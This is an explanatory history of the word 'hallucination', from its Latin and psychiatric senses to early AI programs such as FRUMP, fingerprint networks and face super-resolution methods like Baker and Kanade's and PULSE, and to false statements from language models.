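# The history of the term "hallucination" from image super-resolution to language models

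## What the word means in people and in machines

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is usually a false or unsupported statement that a program presents as sound, such as an invented court case, a book that nobody wrote, or a wrong date of birth. Most people first met the word in this sense after the chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By then, researchers who work with images had used the word for decades, many of them for something they wanted programs to do. Their programs "hallucinated" by filling in plausible detail that a small or damaged picture did not contain, such as the eyelashes in a face only a few dozen pixels wide. The word came to name both a technique and a fault. Its history starts well before computers, because it already had more than one meaning when engineers adopted it.

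### From a mistake to a vision

English took the word from Latin. Lewis and Short's *A Latin Dictionary* translates *alucinari* as to wander in mind, talk idly, prate or dream, and cites a letter in which Cicero says that correspondence ought to ramble now and then. In English, the word first referred to error. Grammarphobia, a blog about English usage, found its earliest example in a comic poem of 1540, whose author says he added notes so that the careless reader would not "hallucinate" in the labyrinths of his learning. In 1604, Robert Cawdrey's *An Alphabeticall table of hard English words* defined the verb as "to deceiue, or blind". A religious book of 1634 describes people in hell who had lived "according to their hallucination", meaning their mistaken belief that they had not been idle.

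The sense of seeing what is not there came a little later. In 1646 the physician Thomas Browne used "hallucination" for a "depraved" vision that receives its objects wrongly. Nathan Bailey still gave only the older meaning in his 1736 dictionary, where the entry *Hadlucination* explains the noun as a blunder or an error of opinion.

Psychiatry fixed the meaning that most people now know. Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves (2015), in *Hallucinations and related concepts*, credit the French psychiatrist Étienne Esquirol with bringing the term into the field in the early nineteenth century. Esquirol wanted one name for false experiences in every sense, because the word "visions" did not fit hearing or taste. He held that a person hallucinates when they are thoroughly convinced of perceiving something but no external object has touched their senses. He separated this from illusion, in which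 a person misperceives a real object. Later writers often credited Esquirol with the phrase "perception without object", but Telles-Correia and colleagues point out that this is wrong. Esquirol held that the patient has no perception, only the conviction of having one, which memory and imagination supply.

The dispute over whether hallucination belongs to the senses or to the intellect continued through the nineteenth century and has never fully ended, but current clinical definitions agree that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus. Barisas, Speed and Sedlak define it this way in *Hallucinations*, a clinical guide. Their example of an illusion, which does have a stimulus, is a crack in the floor that someone mistakes for a snake. They also require that the person be convinced the experience is real. Other specialists drop this condition, and long-known cases support them. In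 1799, for example, a man named Nicolai published an account of phantoms that he saw but knew to be unreal.

Text researchers openly borrowed the clinical idea. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) starts with a medical definition of hallucination, a percept that a waking person has without an appropriate stimulus from outside the body. Such a percept feels real and is hard to tell from true perceptions. The survey compares this to machine-generated text that reads fluently and seems to rest on a real context when it does not, which a reader may not notice at first glance.

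The two kinds of hallucination are thus alike in their effect, and the reader of the text, more than the machine, is in the patient's position. The comparison does not require a program to experience anything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note at the start of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", and some psychiatrists have objected to borrowing the term at all. The idea of perception without a stimulus also fits badly, since a program that enlarges a blurred photograph or summarizes an article has an input. By Esquirol's division, much of what engineers call hallucination would be closer to illusion.

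Grammarphobia instead connects the chatbot sense of "hallucinate" to the verb's meaning in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which was to be in error or to mislead someone. The older meaning fits what chatbots do rather well, but there is no support for it as the origin of the term, because the reason Ji and colleagues give for the choice of word comes from psychology.

### Filling gaps from a prior

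The machine sense of "hallucination" depends on the idea of a prior, meaning the expectations that a system has learned, or that its designers have built into it, before it receives a particular input. People rely on something similar when they read a smudged address and fill in the missing letters from their knowledge of street names.

Suppose someone crops a friend's face out of a group photograph and asks a program to double its width and height. The program must replace each pixel with four. Take a grey pixel with a brightness of 100, on the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, and assume it records the average of the four finer pixels a better camera would have captured. All four might have been 100, as in an even patch of skin, or two might have been 0 and two 200, as at a sharp edge between an eyelash and the skin behind it. About 8.75 million combinations of four whole-number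 values average exactly 100, and the small picture doesn't show which one is correct.

The prior can. In the notation of probability,

p(large picture | small picture) ∝ p(small picture | large picture) × p(large picture).

The left side is how likely a given large picture is, once the small one is known. The first factor on the right measures how well the large picture, when shrunk, reproduces the small one. All the combinations above do so perfectly, so this factor is the same for each, and they differ only in the last factor, the prior. A program that has learned from thousands of portraits gives a high probability to a dark line of lashes at that spot in a face and a low one to random speckle, so it draws the lashes. They will look right, but they may not match the friend's real lashes, because everything finer than the original pixels came from other people's faces.

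A language model has learned to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. When the training text answers a question many times, as it does for the capital of France, nearly all the probability falls on one continuation. As a contrasting example, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and only if it was known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model had thoroughly learned the format of a birthday, and it produced dates that fit the format in place of the missing fact.

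Kalai and colleagues also show why such errors should be expected even from a model whose training text contains no mistakes. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, and for each right date there are 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible. They prove a lower bound on the error rate after the first stage of training, in which a model learns the general distribution of a large body of text. The model's error rate on such facts will be roughly at least the share of them that appear only once in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should be expected to give false answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions. The result holds for models that match the distribution of their training text well. A program that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors but be useless, and later training can teach a model to decline to answer when it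 is unsure.

In the photograph example, the small picture limits what the program can add. The birthday question gives the model no document to work from, so the prior has to supply the whole answer. This difference affects what counts as a mistake.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary, translation or caption has a source, which is the text, image or data that the system is supposed to render. One can therefore check the output for faithfulness (whether the source supports it) and for factuality (whether it is true of the world). Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of programs that compress a news article into one sentence, and their own example shows how the two can differ.

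The article in question, from the BBC, reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It mentions the rivals, the number of votes and the sitting mayor, but nowhere the year of the election. Now take the sentence "Zac Goldsmith will stand in the 2016 London mayoral election." It is true. It is also unfaithful, because "2016" has no basis in the article. One of the programs that Maynez and colleagues tried did add the correct year, presumably from patterns in its training text, and so did the journalist who wrote the human summary. (The program's sentence was still wrong as a whole, since it renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and moved him to the Labour Party.)

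The reverse also happens. If a newspaper misprints a figure, a faithful summary will repeat the misprint and be false.

Whether a true addition is a fault depends on what the text is for. Maynez and colleagues count "2016" as a hallucination but think such additions are acceptable where they make a better summary, though they admit that their field had no consensus on this. A reader of sports news may welcome background that the match report left out, while a doctor reading a summary of a patient's file probably wants nothing added to it.

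Researchers also sort unfaithful output by its relation to the source. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the source, as when an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021. They call it extrinsic when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. An extrinsic hallucination can be true, as the mayoral "2016" is.

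The meanings of these terms have changed over time. Ji and colleagues treat faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination, and they warn that some researchers use the source as the "fact", which erases the distinction between faithfulness and factuality. As chatbots began to answer questions without a source document, researchers usually checked the answers against facts about the world instead. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the resulting confusion with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on question answering might call it correct.

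To solve this, they propose specifying a standard of truth for every test and counting an output as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that standard. This does not settle the mayoral case. If the article is the standard, "2016" is unknown rather than false, so it is not a hallucination unless one also assumes that the article is complete and that anything it omits is untrue. Surveys still separate the two checks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with knowledge of the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the user's instructions, examples in the prompt or the model's own earlier text.

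### Method and error

This report distinguishes hallucination as method, which is deliberately filling in plausible detail that the input does not contain, from hallucination as error, which is unsupported or false output that people take to be sound. Both uses go back to the 1980s. A 1982 report on a program that read text used the word for an error, and a 1985 thesis on fingerprints used it for a method. Ji and colleagues note the contrast in a footnote, writing that hallucination in computer vision, the field that works on images, was "something we take advantage of rather than avoid".

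The same calculation can produce a useful detail or an error, depending on how people use the image. A program that draws eyelashes on an enlarged face does what its makers intend, and a family may be delighted with the print. If the police treat the same print as a record of what a suspect looks like, the invented lashes are an error.

The two uses also differ in how much of the output they cover. Pearson (2024) observes in *Why “Hallucination”?*, an essay on the term's history, that image researchers applied the word to the whole process and to everything it produced, good or bad. The error use covers only the faulty part. A claim that a chatbot hallucinates in five per cent of its answers therefore makes sense only in the error use. In the method use, every image an enlarger produces is hallucinated, and the word is not a criticism.

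Both senses of the word appear in work on images and in work on text. Ji and colleagues note that some vision researchers came to use "hallucination" for an error in which a program reports objects that the image does not show. Maynez and colleagues write that open-ended tasks such as storytelling require a model "to hallucinate text". A story has no source to be faithful to, so the model is expected to invent.

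### How to date a word and trace its path

This history depends on first-use dates, which are easy to misread. Merriam-Webster's *hallucinate* entry gives "circa 1834" for the verb, although Cawdrey had defined it 230 years earlier. Merriam-Webster's notes on dating explain that the date belongs to the oldest sense the entry defines, that the dictionary leaves out many obsolete senses, and that its editors change dates when earlier examples turn up. Its *hallucination* entry dates the noun to 1629, seventeen years before Browne. *Dates and Dating of Sources and Entries* (2020), from the etymology site wordorigins.org, adds that most words begin in speech, which leaves no record, and that libraries have digitized only a fraction of what printers produced. Technical terms are somewhat easier to date, since scientists tend to say so when they use a word their colleagues do not know.

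Claims about the first use in computing differ by almost half a century. Liu and colleagues trace the original notion to work on machine translation published in 2019. Ji and colleagues name a paper from around 2000 on enlarging images of faces. The linguist Ben Zimmer pointed to a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Pearson discusses Zimmer's claim and counters it with the 1982 report. A column in Prospect, *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* (2023), traces the use to models of nerve cells in the 1970s but names no paper.

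Karpathy and the translation researchers were not the first to use the word in computing, because the 1982 report had already used it. The report doesn't establish whether any of them had read it or taken the word from it.

The usual evidence that one use of the word came from another is a citation. The best kind comes with an explanation, as when Ji and colleagues cite Maynez and colleagues and write that they adopt that paper's distinction between faithfulness and factuality. A bare citation is weaker evidence, because it suggests that one researcher knew of another's work but leaves open where the word came from. Pearson looked for a reference to the fingerprint thesis in the 1999 version of the face-enlarging paper and found none, although the two projects resemble each other and use the word in much the same way. The later researchers may have heard the term from a colleague. It would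 also not be surprising if they had thought of it themselves, since "hallucinate" was an ordinary English verb and their program drew things that were not in the picture. Pearson concludes that computer scientists "coined and recoined" the term. Where no document connects two uses, the safest description is two separate coinages with no known link, though an undiscovered letter or footnote could still change that.

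## Two early uses: a text reader in 1982 and a fingerprint network in 1985

The oldest documented use of "hallucination" for a program's mistake dates from 1982. John Tait, a doctoral student at Cambridge with a summarizer of his own, used the word to criticize FRUMP (Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program), which sometimes found things in a story that the story did not contain. FRUMP took stories directly from the United Press International newswire and reduced each to a sentence or two. Gerald DeJong built it as a doctoral student at Yale University and described it in *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (1979).

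### How FRUMP read a story

DeJong gave FRUMP 48 "sketchy scripts", each listing what usually happens in one kind of news event, such as an earthquake, an arrest or a meeting between governments. The script for vehicle accidents had slots for the vehicle, the object it hit, the place and the casualties. FRUMP used clues in the text to pick a script. Its predictor then requested an item for each slot, and its substantiator searched the text for that item and skipped most of the rest. In DeJong's words, FRUMP "continually jumps to conclusions about what the text means".

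This approach let FRUMP interpret ambiguous words without a full grammatical analysis of the sentence. The verb "fired", for example, can mean that someone shot a gun, dismissed an employee or baked a pot. Once FRUMP had selected its script for fighting, the predictor predicted shooting by one of the warring sides, so the program could choose the right meaning. The approach also let FRUMP summarize stories that were new to both the program and its programmers. By DeJong's account, most earlier programs could handle little beyond the examples their authors had built them for.

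When the text lacked the information for a slot, the substantiator could fill it using a rule of thumb. A report of a plane crash in Colorado in December 1978 omitted what the plane had hit, so FRUMP supplied "the ground". This addition was true but extrinsic, as defined in the previous section. A similar rule, that people probably have the nationality of the country they are in, worked less well on a report from the occupied West Bank in March 1979. Israeli soldiers had killed two people at a protest, and FRUMP's summary was "Israeli Palestinians have voiced dissent."

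The clearest false match came from a feature about Paula Blatt, a 78-year-old girdle designer in Cleveland. According to its first sentence, pantyhose had killed her business and she was planning a comeback. FRUMP could not interpret the words between "killed" and "Paula Blatt", so it skipped them. The remaining words matched its script for deaths, which needed only a person who had died and, if possible, a place. FRUMP produced the summary "Paula Blatt has been killed" after about three seconds of computing.

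FRUMP gave each slot it filled a certainty score. It gave Blatt a 10 as the dead person, the same score it had given the anthropologist Margaret Mead a few months earlier, when it correctly reported her death. The score therefore couldn't be used to tell the false report from the true one.

In another news story that FRUMP summarized, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had told visiting American senators that his country had once tested a neutron bomb. FRUMP's only script involving bombs was about war, and the program took "bomb" for a verb. It gave the Soviet Union a certainty of just 3 as the target but left that uncertainty out of its summary, "Russian bombers have attacked Russia." One use DeJong had in mind for FRUMP was to help predict international crises by sorting news reports into friendly and hostile acts between countries, and an invented air raid could distort those predictions.

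DeJong acknowledged these failures and fixed several by adding a word or a script and running the story again. Adding a script for weapons tests, for example, corrected the Brezhnev summary. He did not think this would work for the Blatt story, because nobody would write a script for an old woman trying to revive the girdle trade. A grammatical check would have shown that "killed" applied to the business, but DeJong rejected a full grammatical analysis before interpretation because his design was meant to avoid one. He concluded that a program with only scripts could not reject the false reading, because it had no way to reach the correct one.

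He also ran FRUMP on the newswire for 24 hours on 5 April 1979. FRUMP had a suitable script for 29 of the 368 items that arrived. It handled 11 of those 29 correctly and 2 almost correctly, and it ignored 13. DeJong called the stories that FRUMP appeared to understand but did not "false alarms", and he attributed seven of them to a missing script.

### Tait's complaint

Tait discussed FRUMP as a forerunner of his own program in his thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, which he submitted in December 1982. In a passage that Pearson quotes, he describes a problem close to what DeJong called a false alarm. Tait calls it "the hallucination of matches", because FRUMP had managed "to see in the incoming text a text which fits its expectations", whatever the text said. The Blatt summary fits this description well, since FRUMP looked for a killing and a name in a death report and found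 both.

Tait's phrase compares the text reader to a person who sees what they expect to see. It is narrower than the modern term, because it refers only to a false match between a text and a stored expectation. That is one way to arrive at a false statement, while people now apply "hallucination" to almost any false statement from a chatbot.

Tait's main objection was that FRUMP could get a text completely wrong "without leaving any indication that it has had difficulty". DeJong had presented FRUMP as robust, meaning that it could cope with a wide range of real text, and Tait could not see how a system that did this deserved that description. He thought it would probably be better for the system to produce no analysis and to report that it could not process the text. This is an early argument for abstention, in which a system declines to answer when it is unsure. By Tait's standard, the thirteen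 stories that FRUMP ignored on 5 April were lesser failures than the false alarms.

Abstention would have been hard to add to FRUMP. A rule to produce no summary when certainty was low might have stopped the one about Russian bombers, but it would not have stopped the Blatt summary. The score of 10 indicates that none of the measures available to FRUMP showed a problem with that story.

Tait's own program, Scrabble, also depended on predictions about familiar topics. FRUMP dropped material that did not fit its predictions, but Scrabble carried such material into the summary almost unshortened, on the theory that the unexpected part of a text is likely to be the most important. Scrabble could also treat a passage as having more than one topic. In *Two papers about the scrabble summarising system*, written for conferences in July 1982, Tait described summaries that stayed coherent even when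 the program had not fully understood parts of the text. In his thesis, he claimed that Scrabble was much less likely to mislead than some previous systems.

### Fingerprints from random input

Three years after Tait, Eric Mjolsness of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) used the word for something he was trying to achieve. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) set out to clean up fingerprint images so that a computer could compare them. Examiners and machines match prints by their minutiae, mostly the points where a ridge ends or branches. A complete print has between 50 and 150 of these, and about twelve are enough to establish a match. But sweat pores leave holes in the ridges and stray marks form bridges between them, and both look like minutiae.

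Writers date Mjolsness's thesis to either 1985 or 1986. The title page gives the year 1986, a 1985 copyright, and a submission date of 2 September 1985. Caltech's library record lists that same day as the date of his defence and 1986 as the year of the degree. For the history of the word, 1985 is the right date because the text was complete by then.

Mjolsness started from a kind of network that his adviser, the physicist John Hopfield, had published in 1982. Its units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, each have the value +1 or −1. A number T<sub>ij</sub> gives the strength of the connection between units i and j. The network updates its units one after another by the rule

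new s<sub>i</sub> = +1 if Σ<sub>j</sub> T<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>j</sub> ≥ h<sub>i</sub>, and −1 otherwise,

where s<sub>j</sub> is the current value of unit j and h<sub>i</sub> is a threshold. To store a pattern p, one sets T<sub>ij</sub> = p<sub>i</sub>p<sub>j</sub>. Two units that agree in the pattern then pull each other towards agreement, and two that differ push each other apart.

Four pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose black is +1, white is −1, the thresholds are zero, and the network has stored the stripes black, white, black, white. The input is black, black, black, white, as if a smudge had joined two ridges. The first pixel stays black. The total for the second is (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3, so it turns white, which removes the smudge. If the input is instead four black pixels, with no stripes, the first turns white, the second stays black, the third turns white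 and the fourth stays black. The network settles on the stored stripes with their colours reversed.

Mjolsness planned to use both effects in two stages. In the first, he wanted a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns. He called only this stage "hallucination", and it was meant to give the network the right "vocabulary" of outputs. In the second, he would modify the network so that a real, noisy print produced a clean pattern close to it.

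For the first stage he wrote a formula for the connections instead of storing actual prints. The formula favoured matching ridge directions in neighbouring units and alternating black and white across the ridges, and he adjusted the settings by looking at the results. He therefore designed the prior himself, whereas later face-enlarging programs learned theirs from photographs. Starting from random values, the network typically settled after about ten rounds of updates, which took between one and six hours on his computer, and it produced stripes much like the ridges of a finger.

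In the second stage, Mjolsness first gave the network a simple artificial image, and it settled into a striped pattern that, "sadly, has nothing to do with the input image". The input had set only the starting values, and their effect was lost as the network ran. He then made the image influence the thresholds throughout the run. If this influence was strong enough, the output had to match the input everywhere in black and white, including the noise. A weaker influence let the network make corrections, but below a certain strength the network added defects to a bridged ridge.

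Mjolsness finally tried three small windows cut from a real print. The network found the direction of the ridges but failed to remove a false bridge, and he concluded that it "did only half of its job". He also warned that a network that corrected too much could turn a ridge ending in one of the windows into a branch, adding a false minutia to the print.

He used "hallucination" to name a stage that had succeeded. He did not apply it to the stripes that were unrelated to their input, though many researchers would now. Pearson describes the system's task as imposing a pattern on random data, but that was only preparation. The system was meant to clean real prints, where the output had to stay close to the input.

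Tait and Mjolsness nevertheless applied the word to much the same process, in which a system's output depends mostly on its expectations and little on its input. They judged it differently because their inputs differed. Mjolsness's network was given random values, which contain no ridges to misrepresent, but FRUMP was given a news story and misinterpreted it.

A decade later, Stephen Thaler produced similar effects by simulating the death of cells in trained neural networks. In work he published in 1995, the damaged networks produced patterns they had never learned. Thaler saw these false memories as a possible source of new ideas and built programs for inventing around them. This work mostly became associated with the term "confabulation", which psychiatrists use for filling gaps in memory with false content without intent to deceive.

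### Did Karpathy or Google coin the term?

The linguist Ben Zimmer, who traced the word to Karpathy's 2015 blog post, added that researchers working with Google picked it up in a 2018 conference paper. This account is appealing partly because it links the word to Google and to Karpathy, a founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. One might then suspect that the industry chose the word to make its products' mistakes sound interesting. The writer Naomi Klein argued similarly that AI's builders and promoters had settled on "hallucinate" because it supported their favourite myths. Pearson found her argument so satisfying that he suspected himself of confirmation bias and looked for earlier uses.

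Tait's thesis predates the blog post by 33 years, which rules out both suggested origins. The suspected promotional motive does not fit either, because Tait used "hallucination" to argue that a program did not deserve to be called robust. Companies could still have spread the word without inventing it, and they may have come to like it because it suited them. Pearson separates the question of who coined the term from these later developments, and his evidence covers only its origin.

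Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu had corrected the date before Pearson did. In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), an essay that proposes a different word, they wrote that "hallucination" was used by the 1980s in work on language processing and image enhancement. Pearson credits them with identifying Tait and Mjolsness. Bergstrom and Ogbunu also recalled that in 2015, articles about DeepDream, a Google program that filled photographs with dreamlike shapes, almost always used the word. That may be one reason people associate it with Google and 2015.

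Pearson draws two "genealogies" from these early papers. One runs through work on text, where the word names a failure and Tait's use is the earliest he found. The other runs through work on images, from Mjolsness to the face-enlarging research of Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade around 2000, where the word names a technique. The distinction between the two usages is persuasive, but the claim of descent lacks evidence, because no known citation links either early use to the later ones. Pearson found no citation of Mjolsness by Baker and Kanade, and he offers none that leads from Tait to the translation researchers of the 2010s. Tait and Mjolsness do not seem to be connected either, since Mjolsness does not list Tait in his bibliography.

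## Enlarging small pictures of faces, 1999–2020

Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade, of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, gave "hallucination" its lasting place in image research. Their problem came from surveillance, where security cameras usually cover a wide area from a distance, so a face may take up too few pixels for a face-recognition program to work with. In the technical report *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (1999) described a program that enlarges such faces four to eight times in each direction, giving 16 to 64 times as many pixels. The additional pixels, they wrote, "are, in effect, hallucinated". Baker and Kanade (2000) kept the title and that sentence in a conference paper the following March.

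### Sixty-four unknowns for each measurement

In their model, each pixel of the small picture is the average of a square block of pixels in a larger picture, plus some random noise from the camera. For eightfold enlargement,

small pixel = (sum of the 64 large pixels it covers) / 64 + noise.

The reconstruction constraint requires that any proposed large picture match the small one when shrunk. Each pixel in the small picture gives one equation, so a face 12 pixels wide and 16 high gives 192. The enlarged face, at 96 by 128, has 12,288 unknown pixels, or 64 for every equation.

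A video provides more equations than a single picture because the face shifts slightly between frames, so each frame averages slightly different blocks. In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, Baker and Kanade (2000) showed mathematically that the extra equations help less and less as the enlargement grows.

Rounding is one reason results get worse as enlargement increases. Suppose one pixel in the enlarged picture, at the tip of an eyelash, becomes 50 grey levels darker. At twofold enlargement, that pixel covers a quarter of a pixel in the small picture, which darkens by 12.5 levels. At eightfold, it covers one sixty-fourth, and the darkening is only 0.8 of a level. A camera that records brightness in whole numbers may miss this change, and may miss it again in the next frame. *Limits of super-resolution*, a lecture slide from the University of Washington, lists rounding as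 a major cause of the problem and states that results get much worse beyond about fourfold.

To choose among the many large pictures that fit, programs commonly used a smoothness prior, which gives a higher probability to pictures whose neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. If a block of 64 pixels has to average 100, the prior gives a higher probability to 64 pixels close to 100 than to a line of dark lashes on bright skin, which has sharp edges. As the blocks get bigger, the picture depends more on the prior, and the face blurs. In the journal version of *Limits*, Baker and Kanade (2002) reported that at large enough enlargements this happened with any smoothness prior and any number of small pictures.

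### Borrowing detail from other faces

Baker and Kanade therefore replaced the general preference for smoothness with a prior learned from photographs of faces. Their program first turns each training photograph into an image pyramid, a stack of smaller and smaller copies. Each pixel in a copy is the average of a two-by-two block in the next larger image, so a photograph of 96 by 128 pixels gives copies of 48 by 64, 24 by 32, 12 by 16 and so on. The program records how sharply the brightness changes across and down at every pixel of every copy, along with some related measures of local detail.

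The small input also has a pyramid, but its bottom levels are missing. For an input of 12 by 16 pixels, these are the three largest copies, and the program has to work out the largest of them.

For each position in the large picture, the program lists the features of the input pixel that covers it and of the pixels above that one in the pyramid. It compares this list with the lists from the same position in all the training faces. At the corner of the left eye, for example, it uses only the corners of other people's left eyes. It then picks the photograph with the closest list and copies the fine-scale features from it.

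The most important copied features are the gradients, the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A line of lashes, for instance, is a steep drop in brightness followed by a steep rise. The 64 output pixels that correspond to one input pixel share a list of features, so they all copy from the same photograph, but the next input pixel may match a photograph of someone else. A face of 12 by 16 pixels can therefore combine gradients from as many as 192 photographs.

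Finally, the program looks for the large picture that makes this total as small as possible:

(1 / 2σ<sub>η</sub>²) Σ (small pixel − average of its block)² + (1 / 2σ<sub>∇</sub>²) Σ (gradient in the large picture − copied gradient)².

The left-hand sum grows as the picture differs more from the input, and the right-hand sum grows as it differs more from the borrowed detail. The constants σ<sub>η</sub> and σ<sub>∇</sub> are the expected sizes of the camera noise and of the errors in the copied gradients, and they set the weight of each sum. The formula is another form of the probability rule from the first section, because taking logarithms turns that rule's product into a sum. The total has only one minimum, which the program reaches through repeated small corrections, so the same input always produces the same face.

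### What the tests showed

Baker and Kanade used 596 frontal photographs of 278 people from FERET, a collection made for research on face recognition. They marked the eyes and the tip of the nose by hand so that the faces would line up, and they added eight slightly shifted copies of each picture to the training set. They tested the program on 100 pictures, each of a different person, and left each picture out of the training set when testing on it. They do not mention leaving out other photographs of the same person, and any that remained could have made some of the tests easier.

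Baker and Kanade compared their program with cubic B-spline interpolation, a standard method that fits smooth curves to the existing pixels. At fourfold enlargement, the hallucinated faces had a clearly lower average pixel error (the difference in brightness from the original photograph), though the paper plots the errors on a chart without listing exact figures. The error fell as they added training pictures, and with about 5,000, the program did at least as well as interpolation on almost all of the 100 faces. It also tolerated moderate noise in the input, but its performance fell quickly once the noise reached a standard deviation of about 16 grey levels.

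They combined three shifted versions of a 12-by-16-pixel face to enlarge it eightfold. They reported that the result closely resembled the original, including eyebrows and lips for which the input held "little evidence".

The advantage disappeared when the picture was not a face. On random images the program did about as well as interpolation, and on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse. Its prior came only from faces, and the method did not check whether the input was a face, so it added facial detail to landscapes.

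Baker and Kanade wrote that "no new information has been added" to the enlarged pictures, so in theory a face-recognition program could do just as well on the small ones. They had not yet tested whether enlargement improved recognition, or tried their program on real surveillance footage. They expected enlargement to help people, and thought that a person asked whether they had seen a face before would be "much more confident" with the larger picture. They ran no experiment on this. If the larger picture contains no new information about the person, a witness could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

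The conference paper gives no reason for choosing the word "hallucination". Baker and Kanade (2001) put it in quotation marks in the abstract of a workshop paper, *Super-Resolution*. The 2002 journal abstract describes the program as "a hallucination or recogstruction algorithm". "Recogstruction" combines "recognition" and "reconstruction" and describes the method more exactly, because the program recognizes a local feature, such as the corner of an eye, before it reconstructs the detail. Baker and Kanade had also made the method work on printed text, where the features are parts of letters. But later researchers preferred "hallucination".

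### The name of a field

By 2007 "face hallucination" had become the name of a research problem, and "hallucination" no longer described just the added pixels. In *Face Hallucination*, Liu, Shum and Freeman define the problem as producing a large face image from a small one using many other large ones. They credit Baker and Kanade with introducing it.

Liu, Shum and Freeman wanted an enlarged picture to match the input when shrunk, to have the general properties of a face, such as symmetry, and to have the particular features of the face pictured. They found the results of Baker and Kanade's program noisy in places, and the program could not enforce symmetry because it chose detail separately at each place. Their own program begins with the average of its training faces and adjusts it along the main ways in which faces differ. It then adds fine detail in small patches, choosing patches that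 agree where they overlap.

They tried two versions of the adjustment step. With a "hard" constraint, the enlarged face had to match the input exactly when shrunk, while a "soft" constraint allowed some difference. The hard version came closer to the original photographs, with a typical error of roughly 11 grey levels per pixel, compared with nearly 12 for the soft version and slightly more than 12 for a patch-only method similar to Baker and Kanade's. (These figures are converted from the paper's average scores, which use a logarithmic scale.) The soft version often drew sharper eyes and teeth but made faces look more average. One test picture showed a person in glasses and another showed a face turned to the side. The training set had no examples of either, and the soft version tended to make both look more like an ordinary frontal face.

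Liu, Shum and Freeman acknowledge that the added features can be wrong. In their opening example, the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and teeth all differ from those in the real photograph, although "perceptually we see it as a valid face image". But they also recommend the technique for surveillance, where they say facial details may be crucial for identifying someone. The example does not support that use, because an investigator needs the features to be accurate as well as plausible.

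Other researchers took up the name. Mo, Lewis and Neumann, in *Face Inpainting with Local Linear Representations*, used "hallucinating faces", in quotation marks, as a label for this work, then addressed the related problem of filling in the part of a face that sunglasses hide. Dedeoglu's (2007) doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *Exploiting Space-Time Statistics of Videos for Face “Hallucination”*, extended the idea to video. Yang, Liu and Yang (2013), in *Structured Face Hallucination*, described the goal as producing large images "with fidelity" from small ones. They used "hallucination" as the name of the task, though hallucination with fidelity would sound like a contradiction to a researcher on text summaries.

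### PULSE and the picture of Barack Obama

Enlargements eventually became far more extreme. In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) described a Duke University program that turns a face of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1024 by 1024, or 4,096 pixels for each original one. They called their subject "face hallucination" and aimed to avoid the blur that earlier neural networks produced.

Menon and colleagues traced the blur to the training of those networks, which minimized the average squared difference from the real photograph. Suppose a dark lash is equally likely to fall on either of two neighbouring pixels, so that the true values are either 0 and 200 or 200 and 0. A network that picks one of these at random is right half the time and otherwise has a squared error of 200² + 200² = 80,000, for an average of 40,000. A network that outputs 100 and 100 is never right, but its squared error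 is always 100² + 100² = 20,000. Training therefore favours a grey smear that matches neither possible face. Menon and colleagues wanted the details, so they considered it a defect that such networks are "explicitly penalized for attempting to hallucinate details they are unsure about".

PULSE searches for a new face that looks the same as the small picture when shrunk, rather than adding detail to the picture itself. The faces come from StyleGAN, a program that the chip company Nvidia had trained on photographs from the website Flickr. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so that the first learns to produce convincing fakes. StyleGAN generates each face from a list of 512 numbers, and different lists give different faces.

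PULSE starts with a random list of numbers, uses StyleGAN to generate a face from it, shrinks the face to 16 by 16 pixels and measures the difference from the input. It then changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and does this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. To keep the faces realistic, it searches only among lists similar to those used to train StyleGAN. Nearly all such lists have about the same length when treated as vectors, so PULSE searches on the surface of a sphere. Different starting lists can produce faces of different people, all of which may match the input.

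In tests, PULSE produced convincing faces that matched the originals less closely than those of two older methods. Forty people rated enlarged faces from 1 to 5 for quality. PULSE scored 3.60, close to the 3.74 for real photographs and well above the 2.92 for the best earlier method. But on a standard measure of closeness to the original, where higher is better, PULSE scored 22.0 decibels. The blurry faces of an earlier network scored 25.9, and even bicubic interpolation, which only blends neighbouring pixels, scored 23.4. Menon and colleagues dismissed this measure as irrelevant because they had not tried to recover the original. That is reasonable for a program that invents portraits, but it also means that the high ratings are not evidence of likeness.

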